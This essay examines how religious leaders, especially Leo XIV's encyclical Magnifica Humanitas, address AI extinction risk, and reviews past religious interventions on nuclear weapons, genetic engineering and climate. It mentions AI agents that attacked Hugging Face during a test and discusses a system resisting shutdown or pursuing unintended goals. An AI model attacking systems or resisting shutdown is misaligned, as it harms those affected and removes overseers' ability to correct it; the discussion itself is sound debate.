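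On 23 October, Christian and Jewish leaders at a summit in Rome signed a different statement, urging that AI remain under human control. Christian Daily International's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders* lists Moore among the signatories, along with Walter Kim, the president of the National Association of Evangelicals, and the Israeli thinker Micah Goodman. "Human control" could mean that a doctor checks a machine's diagnosis, or that nobody builds a machine able to resist being switched off. Only the second meaning has much to do with extinction. Kim (2026), in *A Christian Vision for the Future of AI*, describes the statement's five principles as a moral architecture and lists accuracy and transparency first, which suggests that the signatories had the first meaning in mind.

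Kim's association has since issued a policy statement, which Higgins mentions in his column but does not describe. *Athens Summit Moves AI Ethics From Principles to Action*, the association's account of the May 2026 summit, reports that participants looked forward to AI that improves education and cures disease. Neither that account nor Kim's essay is good evidence that the association has thought much about extinction.

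### Other religions and other churches

Judaism, Islam, Hinduism and Buddhism have no single office that could publish the equivalent of an encyclical. Their best-known joint commitment on AI is the Rome Call, which concerns fairness and transparency. Otherwise, individual writers speak for themselves. The Hindu writer who welcomed the encyclical came closer to discussing existential risk than the Muslim and Buddhist contributors to the Future of Life Institute's series did, but one writer's choice of subject doesn't show that Muslims or Buddhists in general ignore extinction.

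Patriarch Kirill of Moscow has given the most explicit warning, that machines might come to regard people as superfluous. But a system with no opinion about people's worth could still harm them because they were in its way.

Some large bodies have not yet taken a position. The National Council of Churches includes 37 American denominations with about 30 million members. Episcopal News Service's *National Council of Churches adopts 4 statements on range of pressing issues* (2026) reports that the council's governing board approved statements on religious freedom, the death penalty, Cuba and voting at its October 2026 meeting. The meeting included a breakfast roundtable on AI, and the council plans a longer meeting on emerging technologies in early 2027. This is slow by the AI industry's standards, but the council is right not to publish a view before it has formed one.

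America's Catholic bishops first addressed harms more immediate than catastrophe. Blaze Media's *They met top tech experts behind closed doors* (2026) describes a 2025 letter in which they asked congressional leaders for human oversight of weapons and of employment decisions, protection for children online, and public accountability when governments use AI. On 16 September 2026, about 30 bishops met for two and a half hours with about seven technology experts from four companies. More than a dozen of the bishops then went to Congress to ask for safeguards. Their spokeswoman, Chieko Noguchi, said recent events had only emphasised the need for action, according to Angelus News' *USCCB creates AI task force, citing Pope Leo's urgent warning*.

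Two and a half hours is enough time to learn why engineers are worried, but not to judge whether they are right. The bishops seem to know this. They set up a task force under Oscar Cantú, the bishop of San Jose in Silicon Valley, and part of its job is to teach bishops and dioceses how the technology works.

The table shows which dangers each statement covers.

| Statement | Extinction | Loss of control | Nearer harms |
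|---|---|---|---|
| Rome Call (2020) | No | No | Yes |
| *Antiqua et Nova* (January 2025) | Yes, mainly through weapons | Briefly | Yes, at length |
| Evangelical letter to Trump (May 2025) | Not in the passages Perrigo quotes | Yes | Yes, the automation of work |
| US bishops' letter to Congress (2025) | Not among the requests Blaze Media lists | Only as human oversight of particular uses | Yes |
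| Call to prohibit superintelligence (October 2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Christian and Jewish statement in Rome (October 2025) | Not among the points reported | In general terms | Yes |
| *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026) | No, according to its critics | Indirectly | Yes, at length |
| Patriarch Kirill's speech (November 2026) | Yes | Yes | Not in the reported remarks |

### What Leo XIV wrote about AI in *Magnifica Humanitas*

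In paragraph 98 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV (2026) begins his account of how AI works by warning that anything people write about AI may soon be out of date, and that even the designers have a limited understanding of their systems. He calls the systems more "cultivated" than "built", because developers create a framework within which the intelligence grows.

This is correct. Engineers choose the data and the training method, but the training process sets the billions of numbers that determine what a model does. Leo goes slightly too far in calling the models' internal processes "unknown", since researchers such as Chris Olah, who spoke at the encyclical's launch, have worked out some of them. But he sensibly concludes that people need more scientific research as well as moral discernment.

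In paragraph 99 Leo calls it a misconception to equate AI with human intelligence, because the machines "merely imitate certain functions" of it. He says they have no body, feel no joy or pain, and have no conscience. He also says they don't understand what they produce, since they lack the emotional, relational and spiritual perspective through which people grow in wisdom. He describes what engineers call learning as "statistical adaptation based on data and feedback", which is a fair account of how companies train models. Whether such adaptation can amount to understanding is a philosophical question, and Leo takes one of the standard positions on it.

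Leo XIV also rejects the idea that AI is morally neutral. He writes in paragraph 104 that every technical tool embodies choices through what it "measures, ignores and optimizes". He applies this to a system that treats some people's lives as less worthy, but researchers who worry about extinction begin their argument from the same point. King Midas's wish went wrong because it took account of gold and ignored food, and these researchers fear that a superintelligence would do the same on a larger scale.

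Paragraph 106 allows for "a slower pace in adopting AI" at times, but slower adoption does not necessarily slow development. If a hospital waits a year to use a new system, the company that makes it can spend that year building a more powerful one. People who fear extinction mostly want to slow development, because a dangerous system could do harm before anyone buys it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July, for example, did so during a test.

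Leo XIV is less restrictive in the next paragraph, where he asks for politics "capable of slowing things down when everything is accelerating". The paragraph is mainly about alignment, which he describes as the moralisation of machines. He thinks making machines moral is not enough if a few people decide the morality, because those who control AI would then impose their moral vision on everyone.

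Leo's objection assumes that alignment works. If a company gave a superintelligence exactly the values of its board of directors, his complaint would apply in full, and the result might even be an existential catastrophe in Toby Ord's sense if the board could then rule everyone forever. But if the company tried to give the system those values and failed, nobody's morality would govern it, and a democratic vote on which values to use wouldn't have helped. Leo doesn't consider this case, which is odd because he writes in paragraph 98 that developers don't fully understand what they are growing. If so, they can hardly count on imposing anything on it.

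In paragraph 110, Leo XIV calls for disarming AI. He wants to free the technology from a race for "ever more powerful algorithms and larger datasets", which he says companies and states run for commercial or geopolitical dominance. Disarming AI means preventing it from dominating humanity. He evidently means domination by the people who own the machines, since he goes on to write about monopolies, though the phrase alone could also describe a machine takeover. Someone who fears extinction can still cite the paragraph, because competition is a main reason companies give for not slowing down. She would have to add the policies herself, since Leo doesn't propose a treaty or a limit on training there.

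Two other passages come close to the subject. In paragraph 94 he repeats Paul VI's warning that scientific progress without moral progress will in the long run "go against man". In paragraph 126 he writes that humanity must never be "replaced or surpassed". He is answering people who want to overcome human limits with technology, but it is hard to see how a company could accept that sentence while trying to build a system better than people at everything.

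### The criticism that he left out extinction

In *Pope Leo XIV is concerned about AI*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström welcomed much of this. He admired paragraphs 98 and 107, and hoped the Catholic Church would join an alliance against the way AI companies are "gambling with our future". But he called it "bizarre" that such a wide-ranging document did not discuss the risk that a misaligned superintelligence might wipe out humanity. He thinks the omission gives readers the impression that this risk is too remote to deserve serious attention.

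Häggström joined two other critics, the journalist Shakeel Hashim and Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI. Hashim complained in Transformer that Leo does not even discuss AGI, and he saw the same weakness in the section on jobs. Leo recommends retraining workers whom machines replace. In Hashim's view, that might deal with a modest rise in unemployment but not with the scale of job loss that AI companies hope to achieve, because if machines could do nearly every job, there would be little to retrain people for. His underlying complaint is that Leo wrote as if the systems of the next few years would be much like present ones.

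Transformer also contrasts the encyclical with *Antiqua et Nova*, which did mention AGI and catastrophic risk. The contrast is fair but easy to exaggerate, because the material Leo dropped was short and undeveloped. *Antiqua et Nova* has one paragraph on existential risk, mostly about weapons, and its passage on scientists' hopes for AGI leads to a warning about idols.

Global Catholic's *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), a friendlier reading, suggests that the pope also treats the technology industry as a single bloc, and so overlooks people in Silicon Valley who work on AI safety for reasons close to his own and who could have told him what was missing.

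### Häggström's explanation

Häggström thinks paragraph 99 is the best clue to the omission. He argues that someone who believes AI only imitates intelligence can easily go on to assume that it will never become capable enough to threaten humanity's place in the world. He calls this position intelligence denial and also finds it in secular critics of AI, including the linguist Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru, who also conclude that existential risk is not a concern.

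Häggström has more respect for the claim that a language model can't be intelligent when it comes from a pope. Secular critics often argue for it on the grounds that the model only predicts the next word or multiplies matrices. He considers this a fallacy, because the human brain is made of particles that understand nothing, yet intelligence emerges from it. A pope can answer that people also have immortal souls, so the brain isn't a counterexample. Häggström doesn't believe in souls, but he accepts that the answer is coherent.

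But this diagnosis does not explain the omission well, because a person can hold the view in paragraph 99 and still worry about extinction. *Antiqua et Nova* denies machines real thought as firmly as Leo does, and a footnote says that people who attribute thinking to machines must specify that they mean calculation rather than critical thinking. Yet it also says that existential risk demands serious attention. Leo himself told reporters in September to take the experts' concerns seriously, and there is no sign that he had changed his mind about machine intelligence over the summer.

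A weaker version of the diagnosis is more plausible. A writer who denies machine intelligence can still see danger, but the denial may affect which danger he sees. Someone who regards AI as a tool will look for the person holding it, and so will notice terrorists, generals and monopolists before he notices a system pursuing a badly chosen goal. That would explain why *Antiqua et Nova* approaches extinction through weapons, and why Leo wrote about alignment as a question of whose values prevail.

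### Whether a machine must understand to be dangerous

Someone can accept everything in paragraph 99 and still think that AI might kill everyone. "Understanding" can mean an inner grasp of things, such as knowing what grief is like, or the ability to use information, for instance to predict what a guard will do or find the weak point in a computer network. Leo denies that machines have the inner kind, but a machine could be dangerous with only the practical kind. A chess program can beat the world champion without knowing what it is like to lose, and a virus can kill millions of people without understanding anything in either sense.

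Each step in the argument for existential risk concerns what a system can do. To resist being switched off, a system would have to detect the attempt and find a way to stop it, but it would not have to fear death.

The best reply is that a lack of inner understanding might limit what machines can do. To take power from humanity, a system would have to cope with situations very different from its training data, and one that only adapts statistically might fail. UnHerd hints at a similar argument. Its writer wanted Leo's philosophical criticism to be stronger, and contrasted the human intellect, which grasps the essence of things, with even the most advanced AI, which jams pieces of data together.

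Perhaps that is right. But once the claim is about what machines can do, it is a prediction that people can test. Anyone who makes it should name a task that no machine will manage, and change their mind if one does. Neither UnHerd's writer nor Leo XIV names such a task, and Leo grants that machines often surpass people in speed and computational capacity. *Antiqua et Nova* concedes even more in a footnote, which allows that a future AGI might appear truly intelligent and insists only that it would "remain functional in nature". A merely functional AGI could do whatever a truly intelligent one could, including cause harm.

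In paragraph 99, Leo writes that the machines have no conscience and do not judge good and evil. This is a reason for more concern, since most people would be alarmed to hear it about a person who was about to become more powerful than any government. Leo could have used the same premises to discuss extinction. His denial that the machines have real intelligence may explain why he didn't, but it does not justify the omission.

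### Replies on the pope's behalf

One of Transformer's readers objected that Hashim was extrapolating too far, because nobody knows whether AI is on an exponential path or in the middle of an S-curve, in which rapid progress eventually levels off. The reader added that warning about the risks could do more harm than good if many people think they are hyperbole.

Leo could reasonably decline to predict superintelligence when its arrival is uncertain, but that uncertainty is a poor reason to leave it out altogether. A harbourmaster who thinks a storm has a one-in-five chance of arriving still warns the ferry captain. The worry about backfiring is more serious, because if a pope raised the alarm about something that never came, fewer people might listen to his next warning. Leo could have reduced that risk by writing conditionally, as scientists do, and saying that if such systems become possible,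 nobody should build them before they know how to control them.

Another reply is that people who are suffering now should come first. Global Catholic describes the encyclical's section on new forms of slavery, which covers badly paid data labellers in the Global South and children who work in dangerous mines. Leo can say who these people are and what would help them. A young woman who sorts violent images for a few dollars a day may well need a pope's help to get newspapers to cover her situation, whereas Geoffrey Hinton can get them to cover extinction without it.

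That is a strong argument about how much space to give each subject, but a weaker defence of complete silence. *Antiqua et Nova* also puts present misuse first, yet it includes a paragraph on existential risk. Leo's encyclical is far longer and includes a recommendation to fast from AI, so it had room to discuss existential risk too.

The text best supports the reply that Leo XIV was writing a moral letter with a limited purpose. In paragraph 97 he says that he does not intend to treat AI comprehensively, because authoritative treatments already exist, including some from within the Church. *Antiqua et Nova* is presumably among them, and he did not withdraw it. Catholics therefore shouldn't read his silence as a ruling that the risk is unreal.

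But in the same paragraph he says his remarks are meant to ensure that human intelligence will always guide technical innovations and determine "their use and limits". A system that escaped human control would defeat that purpose more completely than anything else he discusses, so loss of control belonged in the letter.

### Reports that AI wrote parts of the encyclical

Häggström also reports that large parts of the encyclical are very likely AI-generated. He relies on short analyses by Daniel Filan and by a writer called Linch, who named Anthropic's Claude as the most likely assistant. Häggström calls the evidence overwhelming, but he cites no confirmation from the Vatican, and people who judge authorship by style can be wrong.

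If AI did help write the document, the accuracy of paragraph 98 would be weaker evidence that anyone at the Vatican understands AI, since a model could have supplied the explanation. The paragraph would still be accurate, and Leo is responsible for what he signed, whoever drafted it. Häggström thinks there is "something icky" about letting AI shape documents that may affect how humanity deals with AI, particularly if the system's values differ from people's. That would be a good reason for the Vatican to say how it wrote the document.

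### Whether the record supports the competence objection

Nixon's claim that the Church doesn't understand AI is wrong as he stated it. Leo's account of how developers grow their models agrees with Olah's, and the evangelical leaders described the control problem accurately in a dozen words. A narrower, stronger objection is that neither Leo nor *Antiqua et Nova* explains how a system might come to pursue a goal its makers never intended, which is the centre of the argument about extinction.

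Technical training doesn't reliably fix this. The weakest reasoning about extinction in Evangelicals Now comes from David Watts, a biophysicist. He argues that superintelligence could completely replace humanity only through robots, that robots need electricity and people do not, and that rival superintelligences would probably destroy each other. But an AI system could help kill people with an engineered disease, and the same article mentions that Dario Amodei had written about AI-assisted biological weapons. A war between superintelligences would also be dangerous for people. Gavin Merrifield, who leads Christians in Science, was cynical about AI companies that call for caution just as their share prices look shaky. He may be right about their motives, but that doesn't show whether the danger is real.

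Secular commentators make the same kind of mistakes. For example, Benjamin Jensen referred to a sentient supercomputer, and the Los Angeles Times and Amanda Shendruk cut six years from an extinction forecast. If a priest had made either mistake on television, Nixon could have cited it as a strong example.

There is less evidence about politicians. Trump called the danger a "hoax", and Perrigo wrote in 2025 that many of the White House's AI advisers dismissed the idea that a smarter-than-human system might escape control. These are dismissals rather than technical errors, and they don't show what Trump or his advisers know about the technology. A few examples can't show whether clergy make more mistakes than politicians or journalists.

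Writers outside the Church also commonly leave out extinction. Häggström says the omission is "far from unique" in writing on AI ethics, and he attributes much the same view of machine intelligence to Bender and Gebru, who know a great deal about language models. If leaving out extinction proved that a pope was unfit to discuss AI, it would prove the same about them. The competence objection is a good reason to check what any particular bishop, senator or columnist knows before relying on their account of the risk.

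## What religious involvement has done to public debate

Bishops have previously faced the objection that they lack the relevant competence, sometimes from other bishops. In November 1982, when the U.S. Catholic bishops were drafting a letter on nuclear weapons, Bishop Edward O'Rourke of Peoria, Illinois, doubted that they could tell the president how to get the world out of danger. "If I were that wise, I wouldn't be sitting here in Peoria," he said, according to Ostling's *Bishops and the Bomb*.

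The bishops published their letter anyway, and social scientists then tried to measure its effect. Religious leaders also spoke out on genetic engineering in 1980 and on climate change in 2015. These cases help show whether religious involvement informs people, mobilises them to support a cause, or polarises them by pushing groups that already disagree further apart. It can do more than one of these at once.

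### The American bishops' letter on nuclear weapons

In 1983 the National Conference of Catholic Bishops voted 238 to 9 to approve *The Challenge of Peace*, which condemned any attack on a city's population. The bishops could see no situation that would justify starting a nuclear war. They accepted nuclear deterrence, the policy of preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate, only as a temporary step towards disarmament. They also wanted both superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying new nuclear weapons, a proposal known as the freeze.

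The bishops said they wrote as "moral teachers, not as technical experts" and told Catholics how much authority each part of the letter had. The rule against killing civilians was binding, but Catholics were not bound by the bishops' advice that NATO should promise not to use nuclear weapons first, because it depended on circumstances that people of good will might judge differently.

Five bishops drafted the letter under Joseph Bernardin, then archbishop of Chicago. They included Thomas Gumbleton, who led a Catholic peace movement, and John O'Connor, who ran the Church's ministry to the armed forces. Ostling reports that they held 14 hearings and heard 36 witnesses, including President Reagan's defence secretary Caspar Weinberger, his predecessor Harold Brown, an arms negotiator, physicians and peace protesters. By comparison, the American bishops who met technology experts in September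 2026 spent two and a half hours with about seven people.

An early draft of the bishops' letter allowed nuclear retaliation against military targets. The committee removed that passage after deciding that any nuclear exchange would grow into all-out war, a strategic prediction that bishops had no special ability to make. The bishops were more careful in the final letter. They said they were "highly skeptical" that a nuclear war could stay limited and placed the burden of proof on anyone who claimed it could. People without military training can reasonably ask for such proof when a mistake could destroy whole cities, and a bishop could likewise ask for proof from a company that says it can control a superintelligence.

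### Who wanted the bishops to keep out

The Catholic philosopher Michael Novak accused the bishops of "taking on vocations that aren't theirs". Quentin Quade of Marquette, a Jesuit university, thought the clergy should preach principles and let lay people apply them. But James Schlesinger, a former defence secretary who disagreed with the bishops about deterrence, said they had as much right to comment as anybody else.

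Bernardin said the question of technical competence made him smile, and pointed out that newspaper editors also write about subjects in which they have no training, after studying them and talking to people. That is a good defence of the bishops' right to speak, but the bishops also told their readers that they had a religious duty to consider the bishops' opinion seriously, which an editor doesn't do. A Catholic could hardly treat their letter as another editorial. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *More Harm Than Good* asked what a Catholic commander of a nuclear submarine was supposed to think when his church told him his job was immoral.

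Other critics thought the letter was partisan. *Catholic Bishops Plunge Into Politics*, from the website of the conservative campaigner Phyllis Schlafly, described it as an attack on the Reagan administration and criticized the bishops for getting their information from McGeorge Bundy and Paul Warnke, who had worked for Democratic presidents. That criticism is unfair, because the bishops' committee also heard from Weinberger. But Bundy, Warnke and Robert McNamara, another former Democratic official, then published an open letter supporting the bishops, which made the charge of partisanship easier to believe.

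The letter also drew replies to its arguments. William Clark, Reagan's national security adviser and a Catholic, complained to Bernardin that the 1982 draft ignored American proposals for steep cuts in nuclear arsenals. Novak wrote a rival letter, and in the part that Crisis Magazine published as *Moral Clarity in the Nuclear Age Part II*, he objected that people sometimes judge deterrence against ideals rather than recent history. These replies are a counterexample to Richard Rorty's fear that religious arguments stop conversations. Clark and Novak could reply partly because the bishops relied on the just-war tradition. One of its tests, which an atheist can also apply, is whether a war would do more harm than the evil it is meant to stop.

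It is less clear whether the letter left ordinary Catholics better informed. Crisis Magazine's *Betraying the Bishops* reported that about 125 colleges were developing courses on it, but that many Catholics wrongly believed it urged the United States to disarm unilaterally. The article also accuses people who taught the letter of quoting its praise of non-violence but omitting the passage that accepts armed force in defence of justice. Some bishops may not have understood it much better. Crisis Magazine's *Bishops in the Dark* reported that bishops could not explain terms used in their own letters. The magazine opposed the bishops' politics, so it had a motive to seek embarrassing examples.

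### What the letter did to Catholic opinion

Andrew Greeley, a priest and sociologist, thought the letter had changed many minds. In "Why the Peace Pastoral Did Not Bomb" (1985), he used the General Social Survey, which interviews a new sample of American adults each time. Between the 1983 and 1984 surveys, the share of Catholics who thought the country was spending too much on arms rose by about 20 percentage points.

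A change that large in one year is unusual. Wald (1992), in *Religious Elites and Public Opinion*, confirmed that Catholics had turned sharply against military spending but found that the effect soon faded. In 1985 a Gallup poll found Catholics only five points more likely than Protestants to say the United States spent too much on defence, about the same gap as before the letter. The change had been greatest among Catholics with strong ties to the Church. Devout Catholics had historically been more nationalistic than others, so the bishops had persuaded people who might have been expected to resist.

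The evidence has several weaknesses. The survey asked about military spending in general, while the bishops wrote mainly about nuclear weapons. In 1984 the survey tested three wordings of the question, and Greeley used only the answers to the original, which a third of respondents heard. If about a quarter of them were Catholic, his 1984 figure depended on roughly 120 people, so chance alone could make it wrong by about nine points in either direction. Henry Kenski and William Lockwood found no significant difference between Catholics and Protestants on the two new wordings, but Wald thought the original was better because it was more precise.

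Americans of all religions were also losing enthusiasm for the arms build-up. NORC's *Americans View the Military* reports that support for higher military spending fell from 31 per cent of the public in 1982 to 19 per cent in 1984. Other churches were also speaking against nuclear weapons, and *Religious Strategists* (Davidson, 1983) surveyed statements from religious bodies that together represented more than 100 million Americans. Part of the change among Catholics might therefore have happened without the bishops. But Catholics' opinions on other kinds of public spending hardly moved, so a general shift to the left doesn't explain the change.

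Jim Castelli, who wrote a book about the bishops' letter, thought it succeeded because most Catholics already agreed with it. According to U.S. Catholic's *Bombs away* (1988), Gallup found that 70 to 84 per cent of Catholics supported the nuclear freeze from 1982 to 1984, while a University of Notre Dame study in 1983 found 92 per cent. Castelli attributed the higher figure to the letter. But the Notre Dame study was about parish life, and people active in a parish are more likely than other Catholics to agree with their bishops.

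The bishops had a large network of churches but made little use of it. Wald cites a survey in the diocese of Richmond, Virginia, in which only 10 per cent of parishioners had learned of the letter from the pulpit. By 1987 only about one Catholic in three had heard of it. In 1989, 28 per cent of American Catholics said they had heard their pastor speak about nuclear disarmament, while more than 70 per cent had heard him speak about abortion, homelessness or sexual behaviour. The argument that churches belong in the AI debate because they reach so many people therefore depends on whether priests will preach about AI.

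Research from the 1980s also found that people were no more or less likely to accept the letter's message when they knew it came from bishops. If that is right, the arguments and publicity may have mattered more than the bishops' authority.

The letter's effect on policy is harder to trace. The House of Representatives passed a resolution for a nuclear freeze on 4 May 1983, the day after the bishops approved the letter, but it had been debating the resolution for weeks. Later that month both houses of Congress voted money for the MX missile, which the bishops had criticised in their draft. In December 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed a treaty to eliminate a class of nuclear missiles. Castelli believes Catholics were the driving force behind American efforts at arms control, but the timing of these events doesn't prove it. The Carnegie Council, which studies ethics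 in international affairs, claims more modestly that the letter helped shape the American debate. That is easier to believe, given how many officials felt they had to answer the letter.

### Genetic engineering and the narrowing of debate

In June 1980 the US Supreme Court allowed a patent on a genetically engineered bacterium. Days later, the general secretaries of America's main Protestant, Jewish and Catholic umbrella bodies wrote to President Jimmy Carter. They warned of a new era of "fundamental danger" and said that people who wanted to play God would be tempted as never before. They thought the government was not dealing adequately with the ethical questions and wanted people from across society to advise it.

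A presidential commission on medical ethics examined gene splicing in its report *Splicing Life*, published in November 1982. The commission had asked theologians what was wrong with playing God. It reported that they did not object to gene splicing itself but were concerned with whether people would use it responsibly. The commission took "playing God" mostly as a warning about unforeseen consequences and about who would control such power. It distinguished treating a patient's disease from making changes that the patient's descendants would inherit, and recommended continuing public oversight. The National Institutes of Health, which funds much of America's medical research, later set up a group to review proposals for human gene therapy.

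The religious leaders achieved part of what they wanted, since their letter helped to put the subject on the government's agenda. It made few claims that a biologist could have shown to be false, but it was vague. When officials asked what its most memorable phrase meant, they got an answer that a secular ethicist could have given.

The sociologist John H. Evans thinks debate about human genetic engineering lost something important between the 1960s and the 1990s. In *Playing God?* (2002), he studied writing on the subject from 1959 to 1995, using citations to identify the most influential authors and comparing their arguments. In the 1960s, theologians such as Paul Ramsey argued with scientists about ends, including whether people should try to improve the human species at all. By the 1990s, most influential writers took a few ends for granted, such as respecting patients' choices and avoiding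 harm, and discussed whether a particular technique served them. Evans calls this a change from a "thick" debate to a "thin" one.

He attributes this to competition for influence between professions. Theologians' criticism in the 1960s and early 1970s had attracted public attention, and scientists feared that Congress would respond with restrictions, so they preferred advisory commissions. The commissions' unelected officials could not easily justify favouring one religion's idea of a good life, so they wanted a method that seemed to apply to everybody. Professional bioethicists offered one, based on a short list of principles. Theologians had to argue in the same terms to influence the commissions, and those who refused gradually lost influence.

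In this case, religious arguments dropped out of the debate without anyone having to tell the churches to keep out. A commission on superintelligence could have the same effect if it asked only whether a system would be safe and whether its users had consented. A rabbi who thought people should not build a superior mind, even a safe one, could attend every meeting and find no agenda item that allowed for that objection. Someone with no religion who held the same view would have the same problem.

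Evans's account is plausible, but citations show whom other authors read, not what the public thought. It is also hard to tell from citations whether theologians were pushed aside or left theology to become bioethicists, as some did. Even if Evans is right about the cause, a thin debate may suit a government whose citizens disagree about religion. John Rawls's rules would allow a thin debate there, as long as people could still argue about the purpose of human life elsewhere. Evans's evidence is more troubling if the thick debate also disappeared outside government.

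Public opinion was measured before and after the bishops' letter on nuclear weapons, but no one seems to have done the same for the 1980 letter. It is therefore unknown whether the 1980 letter changed many people's minds.

### *Laudato Si'* and opinion on climate change

In June 2015 Pope Francis published *Laudato Si'*, an encyclical on the environment. He accepted the scientific consensus that human activity was causing most of the recent warming, and argued that rich countries owed a debt to poor ones, which would suffer most. Two Catholic candidates for the Republican presidential nomination objected. Rick Santorum said the Church should leave science to the scientists and concentrate on theology and morality. Jeb Bush said he did not get his economic policy from bishops or the pope.

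Santorum's complaint was odd, because Francis had done roughly what Santorum asked. He took his facts from climate scientists, who largely agreed with one another, and added a moral argument. Doing the same with AI would be harder for a pope, because AI researchers' estimates of the danger differ so much.

Edward Maibach and his colleagues at Yale and George Mason universities tried to measure the encyclical's effect in *The Francis Effect* (George Mason University Center for Climate Change Communication, 2015). They surveyed the same American adults, 905 people according to Commonweal, in the spring before the encyclical was published and again in early October, shortly after Francis had visited the United States. Surveying the same people twice is better than comparing two groups, whose opinions might have differed from the start.

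The share of Catholics who were certain that global warming was happening rose from 31 to 44 per cent, according to Religion News Service's *Pope moves needle on global warming a little* (2015). Asked whether Pope Francis had influenced their views, 6 per cent of Catholics said a lot, 6 per cent some and 23 per cent a little. Climate Access notes that 17 per cent of all Americans reported some influence. Half of the people who reported an influence said they had become more concerned, and 8 per cent said they had become less concerned, according to the National Catholic Reporter.

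These figures are reliable only if people know what changed their minds, and the survey gives reason to doubt that they do. Only 4 per cent of Catholics said their opinion on global warming had changed in the past year, although the share who were certain of it had risen by 13 points. Perhaps people don't think of becoming surer of a belief as changing their minds. The researchers also had no comparison group that had never heard of the encyclical, so other news during those months could explain part of the rise. They claimed only that the pope's teaching had contributed to it.

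Some of the reporting was less careful. The headline of Quartz's *The Pope Francis effect* credited "one speech" with a shift of 10 to 20 points, but the article says that worry about global warming rose by 8 per cent among Americans and 11 per cent among Catholics between two surveys about seven months apart. YouGov found that the encyclical moved some Catholics and even some Republicans, about as much as a report on global temperatures by two American scientific agencies had that January. It added that the earlier report's effect had soon disappeared.

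Nan Li and colleagues found more evidence of polarisation in "Cross-pressuring conservative Catholics?" (2016). They used 1,381 interviews from the week before the encyclical appeared and 1,374 from about two weeks afterwards. Liberals who had heard of the encyclical were more concerned about climate change than liberals who hadn't, but conservatives who had heard of it were less concerned than other conservatives. Conservative Catholics who knew about it also tended to think the pope less credible on the climate. Some may have found it easier to think less of the pope than to change their minds about climate change.

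But people who had heard of Francis's encyclical within two weeks were probably more interested in politics than those who had not, and politically interested Americans were already more divided over the climate. Some of the gap that Li and colleagues found might therefore have existed without the encyclical.

In "Brief exposure to Pope Francis heightens moral beliefs about climate change" (2017), Jonathon Schuldt and colleagues surveyed about 1,200 American adults and briefly showed some of them, chosen at random, an image of the pope before asking about the climate. Those who saw it were more likely to regard climate change as a moral issue. Because they were chosen at random, prior interest in politics cannot explain the difference. But the researchers measured opinions within minutes, so the experiment can't show whether the effect lasted.

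The studies can all be right, because a religious message can raise average concern a little while widening the gap between political groups. This can happen if most people who respond to the message become more worried and a smaller, hostile group becomes less worried. The wider gap makes it harder for politicians to agree.

The encyclical's political effects are uncertain too. Nearly 200 countries adopted the Paris Agreement on climate change six months after the encyclical appeared, but they had been negotiating for years. In the United States, the parties remained deeply divided on climate policy.

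### Belief in the end times and support for action

Religious beliefs about the future can also affect a debate, even when religious leaders do not intervene. David Barker and David Bearce studied one such belief in "End-Times Theology, the Shadow of the Future, and Public Resistance to Addressing Global Climate Change" (2013). Using a 2007 national survey, they compared Americans who believed in the Second Coming, the return of Jesus at the end of the world, with those who did not. Believers were about 12 per cent less likely to agree strongly that the government should act on global warming, even after Barker and Bearce adjusted for party, ideology and other characteristics.

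Their explanation is that people who think the world will end soon have less reason to pay now for a cooler climate in 2100. But the survey shows only that the two attitudes are correlated. Churches that teach the Second Coming may also encourage distrust of government or of environmentalists, and controls for party and ideology might not remove all of that influence.

If impatience causes the effect that Barker and Bearce found, the effect should be weaker for AI. Some forecasters think AI could kill everyone within ten years. A woman who expects Jesus to return in thirty years would expect little benefit from climate policy, but she would still benefit from a law that stopped AI from killing her in five.

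A person who believes that God has already decided how the world will end may see no point in trying to prevent a catastrophe. But Joseph Hutchinson, a pastor who preached on AI and Revelation, gave competition with China as his reason for opposing a slowdown. Catholics who worried about nuclear war were mostly not fatalists. In a 1988 survey of readers of the magazine U.S. Catholic, only 16 per cent thought God would intervene in a nuclear war, and 94 per cent supported gradual disarmament or a freeze. These readers are not typical believers, but their answers show that people who pray about a danger can also support a treaty to reduce it.

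No published study seems to have tested whether end-times belief makes people more or less willing to restrict AI.

### What surveys show about religion and concern about AI

Religious Americans worry about AI, though surveys have mostly asked about its effect on their faith. Christianity Daily's *3 in 5 churchgoers concerned about AI’s impact on Christianity* describes a Lifeway Research survey of 1,200 Protestant churchgoers in September 2025. About 61 per cent were concerned about AI's role in Christianity, including 67 per cent of those with evangelical beliefs and 55 per cent of the others. They were almost evenly divided over whether a pastor should use AI to help write a sermon. Christian Daily's *Most pastors, practicing Christians worry about AI replacing God* describes a survey of 1,514 adults and 442 Protestant pastors by the research firm Barna late that year. Most pastors and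 practising Christians worried about AI replacing God but used AI anyway.

A churchgoer who dislikes computer-written sermons may never have thought about human extinction, so these figures are not good evidence that believers fear an AI catastrophe.

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports on surveys of 838 members of the American public and 582 AI researchers about AI systems that might have experiences such as pleasure or pain. Among the public, more religious people were more supportive of regulating or banning such systems, while among the researchers, more religious people were more likely to agree that governments should encourage their development. The analysis accounted for age, gender, politics and how often people used AI. Religion therefore doesn't lead everyone to the same view, and working with the technology may change what people conclude from their faith. But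 a system could have experiences without being dangerous, so views on such systems are an uncertain guide to views on superintelligence.

In 2023 research, Mustafa Karataş and Keisha Cutright found that thinking about God made people more willing to accept recommendations from AI systems. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), which studies American attitudes to AI, cites their research and other work suggesting that exposure to robots and AI may weaken religious belief. If both findings are correct, religion affects attitudes to AI and exposure to AI affects religion, so a simple comparison of believers with atheists could be misleading.

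Surveys have not reliably established whether believers fear extinction by AI more than other people do. Pollsters also do not seem to have asked whether people would most trust a priest, a computer scientist or an AI company on that danger.

Americans' trust in clergy in general has fallen. In 1985, two years after the bishops' letter on nuclear weapons, Gallup found that 67 per cent of Americans rated the honesty and ethics of clergy as high or very high. In 2024 it found 30 per cent, though business executives were rated lower. That year, Pew asked a different question and found that 76 per cent had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public's interest. Organisers of programmes on AI for churches and mosques say that religious leaders are among the most trusted people within their own congregations. This may still be true, since members know their own pastor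 and Gallup asked only about clergy in general.

Pew Research Center surveyed 3,592 American adults in April 2026 for *How Americans feel about religion’s influence in government and public life* (2026). Most of them wanted churches to keep out of politics, according to Christian Daily's *More Americans say religion is gaining influence*. The view that religious voices should be excluded from the AI debate therefore has some public support, though people who object to sermons about elections might not object to sermons about human extinction.

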